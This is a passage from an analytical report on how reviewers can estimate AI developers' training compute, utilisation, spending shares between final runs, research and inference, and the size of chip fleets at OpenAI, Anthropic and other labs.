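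An error in the FLOP count makes the calculated utilisation wrong. Pedersen and colleagues compared the utilisation figures reported by training software with readings from counters on the chips, which record how often the arithmetic units are busy. For one job on 288 chips, the software reported 54%, which made the job look like one of the best in the fleet, but the counters showed 26%. The software had overstated the size of the inputs to the model's experts, which inflated the FLOP count about threefold. Correcting the count lowered the calculated utilisation to 18%.

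The counters also include the recalculations that developers use to save memory, which the Commission does not count. In one of Nvidia's jobs, utilisation was 34% according to the counters and 26% without the recalculations. Converting between a notice to the Commission and chip-hours requires the lower figure. In tests reported in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026), recalculating every block of the model reduced throughput by about a fifth.

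### Number formats

The 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s used for the invented developer is the H100's rated speed in BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. In FP8, which uses 8 bits, the rated speed doubles to 1.978×10^15 FLOP/s. The choice of format changes the expected chip-hours but not the FLOP that a developer reports to the Commission.

Meta reported 390 trillion FLOP/s per chip when it pre-trained Llama 4 Behemoth in FP8. On H100s, that is 39% of the BF16 rating or 20% of the FP8 rating. Either percentage gives the right number of chip-hours if the reviewer applies it to the matching rating, but applying 39% to the FP8 rating would give half the true number.

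Many developers divide by the BF16 rating even when they train in a smaller format. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) does this for 4-bit training and explains that the result measures effective training speed rather than how fully the 4-bit circuits are used. Tao and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by reporting speed directly, which reached 858 trillion useful FLOP/s per B300 chip in 8-bit training.

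Reviewers may also disagree about the chip's rated speed. Denain and Wu use 1,513 trillion FLOP/s for FP8 on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At the same utilisation, their value gives 31% more expected chip-hours than Nvidia's 1,978 trillion for the H100.

When a run mixes formats, a simple average of the ratings is too high, because the chip spends more time on the slower operations. Pedersen and colleagues instead divide the total FLOP by the time the operations would take at the full rated speed for each format. If half the operations are in BF16 and half in FP8, an H100's effective rating is 1,319 trillion FLOP/s, compared with a simple average of 1,484 trillion. They also followed a run on 6,144 chips that sometimes switched from mixed formats to BF16 alone. When it switched, the chips did useful work at about the same speed, but utilisation rose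 because the rating was lower. A reviewer who compares utilisation over time should therefore check that the format stayed the same.

### Reinforcement learning

Post-training by reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training because the model has to generate long answers before it can learn from them. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that generating them took 84–91% of the processing time in two training jobs, and *EfficientRollout* (2026) puts the average at nearly 70%. Memory speed limits generation because the chip runs the model again for each new token. Chips that finish early may also have to wait for the longest answer in the batch.

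There is little agreement on what utilisation to assume. The main text of Denain and Wu's article gives 5–20% for reinforcement learning, but its appendix gives 1–10%. Suppose a tenth of the invented developer's 5×10^25 FLOP was reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation, and the rest ran at 35%. The reinforcement learning alone would take 28 million chip-hours, and the whole run would take 64 million, compared with 40 million if all of it ran at 35%.

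Reinforcement learning can take more chip-hours than pre-training. Reflection ran Beam's main reinforcement learning campaign on about 10,500 chips for around four weeks, or roughly 7 million chip-hours, more than twice as many as pre-training. Whether the campaign also used more compute depends on utilisation. It would come to 6×10^23 FLOP at 1% utilisation and 6×10^24 at 10%, compared with 3.3×10^24 for pre-training.

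Published utilisation figures may also leave out most of the chips. *ThunderSync* (2026) measures utilisation only on the chips that update the model, and excludes those that write the answers. Beam had between 3.9 and 5.4 chips writing answers for every chip updating the model, so such a figure would cover only about 16% to 20% of its chips. The reviewer needs a separate estimate for the rest.

### Fleets with several kinds of chip

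For a run on mixed hardware, the Commission tells developers to average the chips' rated speeds, weighted by the number of each type. If the invented developer had 60,000 H100s and 40,000 A100s, the average would be 713 trillion FLOP/s. At 35% utilisation, its run would take 56 million chip-hours.

The fleet average gives the right answer only if the run used both kinds of chip in the same proportion as the fleet. If the run used only H100s, it took 40 million chip-hours. To find its share of the fleet's capacity, the reviewer should then convert the fleet to H100-equivalents. The fleet is equivalent to about 72,000 H100s, which provide 631 million H100-equivalent hours a year, and the run used 6.4% of those hours.

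The conversion still assumes that faster chips do proportionally more useful work, which may not be true. Each of Beam's chips counts as about 2.3 H100s by rated speed. But at 18% utilisation, a chip rated at 2,250 trillion FLOP/s achieves 405 trillion, about the same as an H100 achieved when training Llama 3.1. This doesn't show that the newer chip is no better, because Beam is a mixture of experts and Llama 3.1 is not. Even so, a reviewer should not assume that a utilisation figure from an older fleet applies to a newer one.

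### Matching spending to models

Developers pay for a training run months before they release the model, so Denain and Wu compare a company's spending in one period with the models it released in a period one quarter later. For MiniMax, a Chinese developer, they compare spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025. Epoch AI used the same lag for OpenAI's 2024 spending and calls it a rough heuristic. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's training probably ran from May to September 2024. OpenAI released the model in February 2025, so counting only models released in 2024 would have left out that year's most expensive run.

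A reviewer with job records can use the run's actual dates instead, but if the fleet is growing, the run's share of capacity still depends on the period it is measured against. Suppose the invented developer's fleet grew steadily from 60,000 to 140,000 H100s during the year. The 40 million chip-hours would be 26% of the fleet's capacity in the first quarter, 14% in the last quarter, and 4.6% over the full year. Using the year-end chip count instead of the average would overstate the year's capacity by 40%.

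Accounting rules can also shift costs between years. Press reports of OpenAI's 2024 finances included $1 billion for research compute that the company was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and counted $2 billion of actual spending, which brought the total for research and training to $5 billion. If OpenAI was spreading the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion, and the same final training runs would be a smaller share.

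## What shares of compute normally go to final training, other research and inference?

In March 2026, Denain and Wu compared three commercial developers: OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Final training runs took between about a tenth and a quarter of each developer's research compute spending. The split between research and inference varies more widely. Research took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, but about 95% of Z.ai's compute spending in the first half of that year. If these shares were stable, a reviewer could use them to predict what another developer should report.

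### Final runs at three companies

MiniMax and Z.ai, which listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, state their spending on research and development compute in their filings. Denain and Wu used those amounts as denominators. For the numerators, they estimated the FLOP used to train each released model and converted the totals into dollars. When a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's training only once. OpenAI had published no such accounts, so its $5 billion comes from documents that investors received in September 2024 and journalists later saw. Epoch AI warns that these documents include projections for the last quarter of the year.

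| Developer | Spending period | Research compute spending | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Denain and Wu did not know the utilisation of the runs or the price per chip-hour, so they calculated the cost 50,000 times. Each time, they drew a utilisation, a price and, for models without published details, a FLOP count from ranges of plausible values. The shares in the table are the medians of the results.

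Within each draw, every model had the same price and the same utilisation for a given type of training, because Denain and Wu reason that these depend mostly on the market and the period. Sharing these values widens the range of results, because a guess that is too high for one model cannot cancel one that is too low for another. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles, the price varies by a factor of 2 and the utilisation of pre-training by a factor of 2.3. A run that costs $10 million with the cheapest combination costs $47 million with the most expensive one.

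The numerator and denominator also use different prices. The denominator is what MiniMax actually paid, while the numerator uses assumed prices with a median of about $2.12 per chip-hour. If MiniMax paid a contract price of $1.50 per chip-hour, its final runs cost less than the estimate, and their share was about 16%.

### How much depends on one model

Hailuo 02, a video generation model, is the least certain item in MiniMax's total. Denain and Wu estimate that its training cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They consider this reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of the company's 2025 revenue, and companies tend to spend more on training the models most important to their business. This is weak support, since a popular product can run on a model that was cheap to train.

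Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (90% interval 6.4% to 23.5%), close to the other two companies. This estimate is biased downwards because the $141 million denominator still includes whatever MiniMax spent on experiments for Hailuo. If Hailuo's experiments took 32.7% of research compute, in line with its share of revenue, the denominator would shrink to $95 million and the other models' share would be 18%. Keeping the full denominator and adding $51 million for Hailuo 02 to the cost of the other models would bring MiniMax's share to about 48%.

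OpenAI's figure depends even more on a single model. The geometric means of Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5, used because the ranges are wide, give a cost of about $390 million, or four-fifths of the $480 million for all final runs. If OpenAI had postponed that run until 2025, final runs would have taken about 2% of its research compute spending in 2024. The range for the video model Sora Turbo is also wide, from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, or $1.6 million to $160 million at 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

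The denominators also have problems. In a separate breakdown, Epoch AI lists $142 million of research compute for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025, nearly the same as the $141 million for the twelve months ending on the same date. Both can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing in the last quarter of 2024. If it spent as much that quarter as it averaged in the next three, the twelve-month total was $189 million and final runs made up 17% of it.

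For Z.ai, the same breakdown gives $183 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves only $33 million of the $216 million for the previous half-year. If the two figures cover the same costs, Z.ai's spending rose more than fivefold from one half-year to the next, so shifting the period by one quarter could change its share considerably. Denain and Wu's total includes only fees for outside compute services, but Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment, so its actual compute spending is somewhat larger and the share somewhat smaller.

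These figures would probably be higher as shares of FLOP, because experiments usually have lower utilisation. If other research ran at half the utilisation of the final runs, the final runs would account for about 18% of the research FLOP at OpenAI, 37% at MiniMax and 22% at Z.ai. The gap between dollar and FLOP shares narrows if the final runs included a lot of reinforcement learning. It could widen or narrow if experiments ran on older chips that cost less per hour but did less work. A reviewer with a cloud bill can therefore use the dollar shares directly, but one with a total in FLOP needs to convert them first.

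Denain and Wu also asked whether companies behind the frontier use a larger share of their research compute for final runs. These companies can skip many experiments by reading what the leaders publish, hearing rumours about what works, or training on the output of the leaders' models. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models to train MiniMax's own models. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, and the uncertainty about Hailuo 02 alone is large enough to explain MiniMax's higher share.

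### Measurements from developers' own records

Researchers with access to a developer's internal records have found much higher shares for training. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) studied the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its models' weights, data and code. Development work had about half the environmental impact of the final training runs. If compute was split the same way, final runs took about two-thirds of the compute used for development and final training combined.

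The result differs from OpenAI's 10% partly because the two studies counted different things. Morrison and colleagues counted only the development work behind a particular set of models, while Denain and Wu included all of OpenAI's spending on research compute, even for projects that led to no released model. OLMo is also a small project by commercial standards, and a group with a limited budget may not be able to afford nine dollars of experiments for every dollar of final training.

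*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) analysed six months of job records from two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute. Pre-training used 69.5% of the chip time on one cluster and 94.0% on the other, but was only 0.9% and 3.2% of the jobs. On the second cluster, evaluations were 92.9% of the jobs and used 0.8% of the chip time.

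These percentages are grouped by job type, and "pre-training" in the records can include runs that crashed or never led to a release. A developer could therefore use 94% of a cluster's time for pre-training but only a small share for the final runs of released models. The clusters may also have been reserved for particular kinds of work. If a company does its large runs on one cluster and its experiments on another, the training share will be very high on the first and very low on the second, so a reviewer needs to see both.

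### Research and inference

Epoch AI has estimated how Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai split their compute between final training, other research and inference, and its work on OpenAI allows the same comparison. The amount of compute a developer uses for inference depends on how many customers it has and how much they use its models, which has little to do with how much research it does. Z.ai, for example, had revenue of only $27 million in the first half of 2025 and needed little compute to serve its customers.

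| Developer | Period | Research compute | Inference | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About half | About half | About 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

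The Anthropic figures come from press reports. Epoch AI counted the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training as research compute. It derived the $2.7 billion for inference from the company's projected revenue of $4.5 billion and gross margin of 40%, which leaves 60% of revenue for the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI calls these estimates somewhat speculative, because it is not always clear from second-hand reports which costs a figure includes.

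Companies also differ in whether they pay for the compute that cloud providers use to sell their models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud services, and Anthropic pays for the compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that this made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total compute in 2025. OpenAI did not pay for the compute that Microsoft used to sell OpenAI's models, which Epoch AI estimates at up to about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. If Anthropic excluded this kind of compute, its inference share would fall from 40% to about 33%. If OpenAI included all of Microsoft's, an even split could become about 60% inference.

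#### OpenAI in 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute was split "roughly evenly" in 2025, with about half going to research. OpenAI's research compute probably still grew in absolute terms, since half of its reported $16.3 billion in cloud spending is about $8 billion, up from $5 billion the year before. Other evidence gives quite different splits.

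*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) starts from a reported gross margin of 33% for OpenAI. On revenue of about $13.1 billion, that implies $8.8 billion in inference costs, or 54% of OpenAI's cloud spending. But elsewhere the article puts inference at 40% of OpenAI's compute.

Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts. Microsoft, OpenAI's main cloud supplier, charged it $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion for "cost of revenue", the accounting term for the cost of providing a product. If the first amount was all research compute and the second was all inference, inference made up 36% of the total.

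But Microsoft's charges totaled $17.2 billion, more than OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute from all its suppliers, so they probably include something besides compute. They may include the roughly 20% of revenue that OpenAI passes on to Microsoft, which Sevilla and colleagues point out would normally fall under cost of revenue. Subtracting 20% of revenue, or $2.6 billion, lowers the inference share to 25%.

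An earlier leak suggests the opposite. According to Where's Your Ed At's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*, OpenAI spent $5.02 billion on inference with Microsoft in the first half of 2025. Press reports had put OpenAI's total cost of revenue for the same period at $2.5 billion.

| Estimate of OpenAI's inference in 2025 | Compared with | Inference share |
|---|---|---|
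| $3.4 billion, Microsoft's cost-of-revenue charge minus 20% of OpenAI's revenue | $14.0 billion, that amount plus Microsoft's research charge | 25% |
| $6.05 billion, the full cost-of-revenue charge | $16.6 billion, that amount plus Microsoft's research charge | 36% |
| $8.8 billion, from the gross margin | $16.3 billion, reported cloud spending | 54% |
| $10.0 billion, twice the leaked first-half figure | $16.3 billion, reported cloud spending | 62% |

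The way OpenAI accounts for free users may explain part of the spread. Sevilla and colleagues cite a press report that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying users, out of more than $8 billion in total. They suspect that OpenAI booked the cost of serving free users as sales and marketing, because its reported marketing spending had jumped. The audited accounts show that sales and marketing spending rose from $1.11 billion in 2024 to $5.73 billion in 2025. But Microsoft's charge under that heading was only $527 million, so the explanation holds only if other cloud companies supplied most of the compute for free users or OpenAI divided the cost some other way.

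A reviewer who assumes that "cost of revenue" equals total inference spending could therefore be wrong by billions of dollars. Research and development expense is also hard to use because it includes more than compute. OpenAI's was $19.18 billion in 2025, but Microsoft's charges made up only 55% of that, and salaries made up much of the rest. For 2024, using the full $7.81 billion expense instead of the $5 billion for compute would lower the share of final runs from 9.6% to about 6%.

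#### Google and Meta before chatbots

Before chatbots became popular, large technology companies used most of their AI computing for inference. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) found that inference used about three-fifths of Google's machine learning energy and training used about two-fifths in each of the three weeks measured, in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021. *Sustainable AI* (Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2022) reported that Meta divided the power capacity of its AI systems into 10% for experiments, 20% for training and 70% for inference.

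Those systems did different work from today's language models. Much of Meta's AI computing went to recommending posts and advertisements to billions of users, and the company regularly retrained its recommendation models on new data. Its 2:1 ratio of training to experiments is therefore a poor guide to a developer that trains a few very large models a year. The figures are also for energy and power capacity, which do not convert directly into dollars or chip-hours.

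At companies such as Google and Meta, AI laboratories share chips with search, advertising and cloud customers. Epoch AI tries to exclude those other uses when it estimates the laboratories' compute, but says the boundary is not always clear. If a reviewer divided the compute used for Meta's final language-model training runs by the capacity of all its chips, the result would greatly understate the size of those runs relative to Meta's language-model research.

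#### The 2026 filings

Denain and Wu hoped that stock-market listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide better data. Anthropic filed its registration statement, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), with the SEC on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the company's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion for the six months to 30 June, when its revenue was $16.286 billion. This total is much more reliable than a press report, but it combines research with inference, so it gives only an upper limit for each.

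The filing does show how quickly the relationship between compute and revenue can change. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost about twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of revenue a year later. Anthropic attributes the change to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance. A reviewer who applied the 2025 ratio to revenue in the first half of 2026 would have estimated compute spending at more than $32 billion, over three times the actual amount.

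Anthropic's contracts with Microsoft, Google and Amazon also require minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. The minimums total about $269 billion over terms that end between 2033 and 2036. If Anthropic used less than the minimum, part of its bill would pay for unused capacity, and a reviewer who assigned every dollar to research or inference would overstate at least one of them.

New capacity will change the shares again. Anthropic has agreed to rent Nvidia-based capacity from SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business. Zinner reports that this will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all of it, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure expense averaged $1.5 billion a month in the first half of 2026, so a training run of a given size would take a much smaller share of its compute spending in early 2027 than in early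 2026. SpaceX's chip spending overstates the compute available for its own models, because it rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

### Anthropic's allocation for one week in July 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how it divided its research compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures that could help the public follow AI development: how compute is allocated, how much research AI does itself, and how well people oversee AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own).

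Anthropic estimated that, from 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6% of its research compute and AI-driven research and development used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Both figures are shares of research compute, so they do not show how much compute Anthropic used for inference. They also do not separate final training runs from experiments, which is the breakdown a reviewer of reported training compute most needs.

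The method relies on Anthropic's own classification of its work. Some projects could fit under both headings, such as a safety experiment that an AI agent designs and runs, so we can't safely add the two figures and treat the remaining 82% as ordinary research by people. It is also unclear whether "AI-driven" compute covers only the chips that run an agent or also the chips that run the experiments it starts. Including the experiments would give a much larger number if the agent launched large training jobs.

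Even an accurate eight-day snapshot can give a misleading idea of final training's annual share of compute, because the company's largest runs can last months. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips for research and uses 60,000 of them for a final training run for 90 days of the year. Final training takes 60% of research compute during the run, none during the rest of the year, and about 15% over the whole year.

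Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and have them monitor figures like these. The first results suggest that the evaluators may not be free to publish much. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions, but outsiders cannot use the redacted evidence to form their own expectations.

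### Is there a normal range?

No range for final training's share of compute is narrow enough to show that a developer has under-reported its training compute. Denain and Wu's shares, 9.6% to 22.6%, come from three companies in one period each. Reasonable changes to the assumptions move MiniMax's share from about 12% to 48%, and different timing for one run could have lowered OpenAI's to 2%. Outside these three companies, the OLMo project's share is about 67%. The figures do support the weaker conclusion that a commercial developer can spend most of its research compute on things other than final runs without hiding anything.

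The shares are probably also changing. Growth in reinforcement learning raises the share that goes to final training runs. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 costs, it assumed that the company's reasoning models needed an extra 1% to 30% of the compute used to train their base models. For Reflection's Beam in 2026, reinforcement learning took more chip-hours than pre-training. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on pre-training and $900 million on other research, so its final run takes 10% of the total. If it adds $200 million of reinforcement learning to the final run and changes nothing else, that share rises to 25%.

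AI-driven research would lower final training's share of research compute if agents ran additional experiments. The effect is still small when AI-driven research uses 12% of research compute. A developer whose final runs take 10% of research compute would have had a share of 11.4% without the agents. If AI-driven research grew to half of research compute while everything else stayed the same, the share would drop to 5.7%. If agents instead replaced experiments that people would have run, the share might not change.

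Faster researchers could also increase the demand for experiments. Research depends on both labour and compute, so doubling researchers' speed does not double the pace of research. METR (2026), in a note on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's staff, guesses that the pace would double when researchers become about 3.5 times as productive. In a simple economic model where research output is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, 3.5 times the effective labour with the same compute doubles the output. It also doubles the value of an additional chip-hour for experiments, which gives the developer a reason to move chips to experiments from inference or final runs.

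The model leaves out ways AI could save compute. A researcher with good AI tools might choose better experiments, find bugs before a job starts, or make the code run faster, and so learn more with the same chips. Research also competes with customers' use for chips. At OpenAI, research's share of compute fell between 2024 and 2025 because inference grew faster, even though AI tools were already helping its researchers. The argument is a good reason to expect more experiments in total, but it isn't enough to predict what share of a growing supply of chips they will use.

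The public shares are most useful for helping a reviewer decide what to ask. If a developer spent $1 billion on research compute, the three-company comparison would suggest final runs worth between $96 million and $226 million. If the developer reported only $50 million, or 5%, it may have left out a run, or its largest run may have fallen in the following year, as could easily have happened with GPT-4.5. The reviewer can ask for the dates of the large runs and check whether a later report includes them. If the developer instead reported $600 million, the reviewer should ask how it managed with so few experiments and whether its research total leaves out a cluster.

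## How well can outsiders estimate a developer's fleet?

A training run's share of capacity depends on the size of the developer's fleet, which few developers publish. An auditor could get the size from the developer's records, but outsiders have to infer it from electricity, money, chip sales or buildings. Epoch AI estimated it for five laboratories in its AI Chip Users explorer, launched in September 2026. The estimates cover all the chips available to each laboratory for research, training and inference, including idle ones.

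There are four routes to an estimate:

- fleet = power capacity ÷ power needed per H100-equivalent
- fleet = yearly rate of cloud spending ÷ (price per H100-equivalent hour × 8,760 hours)
- fleet = chips the parent company has bought × share already running × laboratory's share
- fleet = chips at known data centres × share that the developer uses

The choice of route depends mostly on what each company has disclosed.

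| Laboratory | Main route | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Power | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | Chip purchases | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | Power | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Chip purchases | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Known sites | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

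Epoch AI repeats each calculation many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges and reports the interval that contains 90% of the results. If the analysts chose a range badly, the interval will be wrong.

### OpenAI's power and cloud bills

OpenAI has disclosed year-end power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and, by its own estimate, 1.9 GW in 2025. These figures are rounded, so each could be off by up to 50 megawatts (MW), which is a quarter of the 2023 figure but less than 3% of the 2025 one.

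Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI's power figure refers to IT power, the most that its servers and network equipment can draw. If it instead refers to facility power, which also covers cooling and electrical losses, the fleet is smaller.

The number of H100-equivalents a megawatt can support depends on the chips' generation. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other IT equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents. A megawatt therefore supports 690 H100-equivalents if the chips are H100s and 1,210 if they are GB200s. OpenAI's 1.9 GW would support 1.3 million H100-equivalents in the first case and 2.3 million in the second.

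Epoch AI estimates the mix by assuming that OpenAI rents on long contracts and keeps its old chips, so the chips it adds each year resemble what Nvidia was selling shortly before. This gives the median of 1.74 million.

The spending-based estimate starts from press reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing a year's spending by the price of renting one chip for a year gives the average fleet for that year, which is well below the year-end fleet if the company is growing. If OpenAI's spending grew steadily over the two years, it was running at about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. At $1.70 per H100-equivalent hour, that would pay for the 1.64 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's spending estimate, while the $16.3 billion total would pay for only 1.1 million.

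| OpenAI's fleet | From power | From spending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) | Spending 32% higher |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) | Spending 6% lower |

The 2024 estimates differ by much more, though their intervals overlap. Older, more expensive contracts may explain some of the gap. Assuming the same steady growth, OpenAI was spending about $10 billion a year at the end of 2024, so a fleet of 384,000 would have cost about $3 per H100-equivalent hour. One-year H100 rental prices were about that high in 2023 but fell to just over $2 in 2024. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate for both years because OpenAI disclosed its capacity directly, while the spending estimate needs more assumptions.

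The estimated growth rate also depends on the route. Between the two dates, OpenAI's fleet grew 4.5-fold according to the power estimates and 3.2-fold according to the spending estimates. A reviewer looking for a sudden change in a developer's ratios should therefore use the same route for every year.

### When agreement between routes is evidence

Agreement between two figures confirms nothing if one was derived from the other, as when a developer calculates its energy use from its reported compute. OpenAI's two estimates are better evidence because their main inputs are different. One is based on gigawatts and the power per server, and the other on a cloud bill and the rental price, so both would be wrong by the same amount only if separate errors happened to coincide.

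The routes are not completely independent, though. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a forerunner of the September estimates, interprets OpenAI's figure as IT power partly because the result agrees better with the estimate from chip-hours. If OpenAI meant facility power, its fleet at the end of 2025 was just over 1 million H100-equivalents, below the bottom of the spending interval. The choice is reasonable, since technology companies usually quote IT power. But because the interpretation was chosen partly for making the two estimates agree, not all of their agreement counts as confirmation.

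Estimates based on power and on spending may also miss the same chips. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and OpenAI's power and spending figures probably both exclude that capacity. The two estimates could therefore agree even though both leave it out.

A supplier's records would be a stronger check. Nvidia has disclosed, without giving a number, that "one AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting from Nvidia's cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so OpenAI's 1.74 million would be about 13% of them. That share fits Nvidia's description, but a fleet half or twice the size would fit it too.

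### Anthropic's conflicting figures

For Anthropic, the same two routes give quite different pictures.

| End of 2025 unless stated | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud spending during 2025 | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | 42% |
| Yearly spending rate, assuming steady growth | $11 billion | $24 billion | 44% |
| Power capacity | 1.4 GW | 1.9 GW | 74% |
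| Epoch AI's fleet estimate, from power | 1.19 million | 1.74 million | 68% |

The 1.4 GW estimate of Anthropic's capacity comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. OpenAI had a reason to make Anthropic look small. If it underestimated Anthropic's capacity, the real figure was higher and the conflict with Anthropic's spending is worse. OpenAI may also have guessed wrong in either direction, which Epoch AI allows for with a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

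The spending figure is also uncertain, because Epoch AI takes its Anthropic data from press reports of projections the company made in December 2025 rather than from audited accounts.

One of several possible explanations Epoch AI offers for the conflict is that Anthropic grew late in the year, when new chips add to year-end capacity but little to the annual bill. To match the power ratio at OpenAI's cost per megawatt, Anthropic would have needed to be spending about $18 billion a year by the end of December. Later figures make that unlikely. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which leaves $3.3 billion of its half-year total for the first quarter. The first-quarter figure is equivalent to $13 billion a year, or 55% of OpenAI's rate at the end of 2025. Late growth can therefore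 account for less than half of the gap.

Cheaper chips could account for the rest. Anthropic used many of Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU chips, while OpenAI relied mainly on Nvidia. Epoch AI's fleet estimates fit the spending rates only if Anthropic paid about $1.00 to $1.30 per H100-equivalent hour and OpenAI about $1.60. That gap is believable, since the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's seventh-generation TPU costs 44% less per hour to own and run than an Nvidia GB200 of similar speed. However, a cloud company doesn't have to pass all of that saving on to customers.

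Differences in power efficiency explain much less. A megawatt of Amazon's Trainium2 chips provides about 750 H100-equivalents, compared with about 980 for the rest of Anthropic's fleet. This is mainly why Anthropic had 74% of OpenAI's power but only 68% of its estimated computing capacity. Raising the assumed Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% of Anthropic's power lowers the fleet estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100-equivalents.

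The remaining possibility is that the bill and the power figure cover different things. For example, if the 1.4 GW was facility power, Anthropic's IT capacity was lower, which would explain part of the conflict.

Known sites provide a partial check. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100-equivalents, reportedly installed for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's total Amazon Trainium capacity at 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, including a site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably also uses. At OpenAI's price of $1.60 an hour, Anthropic's $11 billion would have covered about 770,000 H100-equivalents. That leaves only 70,000 to 270,000 for all the TPUs and Nvidia chips it rented elsewhere, which seems low. This suggests that Anthropic had a larger fleet and paid a lower price.

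Extrapolating from one site to a larger total is riskier. Epoch AI once used Project Rainier to estimate Amazon's total Trainium2 volume at about 2.5 million chips. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for its chip sales data records that it cut the estimate to 1.4 million in March, after Amazon disclosed its own figures.

Published figures that agree are not always independent. *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh, 2026) gives Anthropic's 2025 capacity as 1.4 GW, the same as OpenAI's estimate. Unless that number came from Anthropic or its suppliers, it may be a repeat of OpenAI's estimate.

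Anthropic's growth is also hard to measure. Epoch AI had no power figure for 2024, so it estimated from spending that Anthropic had 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of that year. Compared with 1.19 million a year later, this implies 5.7-fold growth, but the two numbers come from methods that give different results. Using spending for both dates, with a price of $1.60 at the end of 2025, gives 3.7-fold growth.

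### Delay between sale and use

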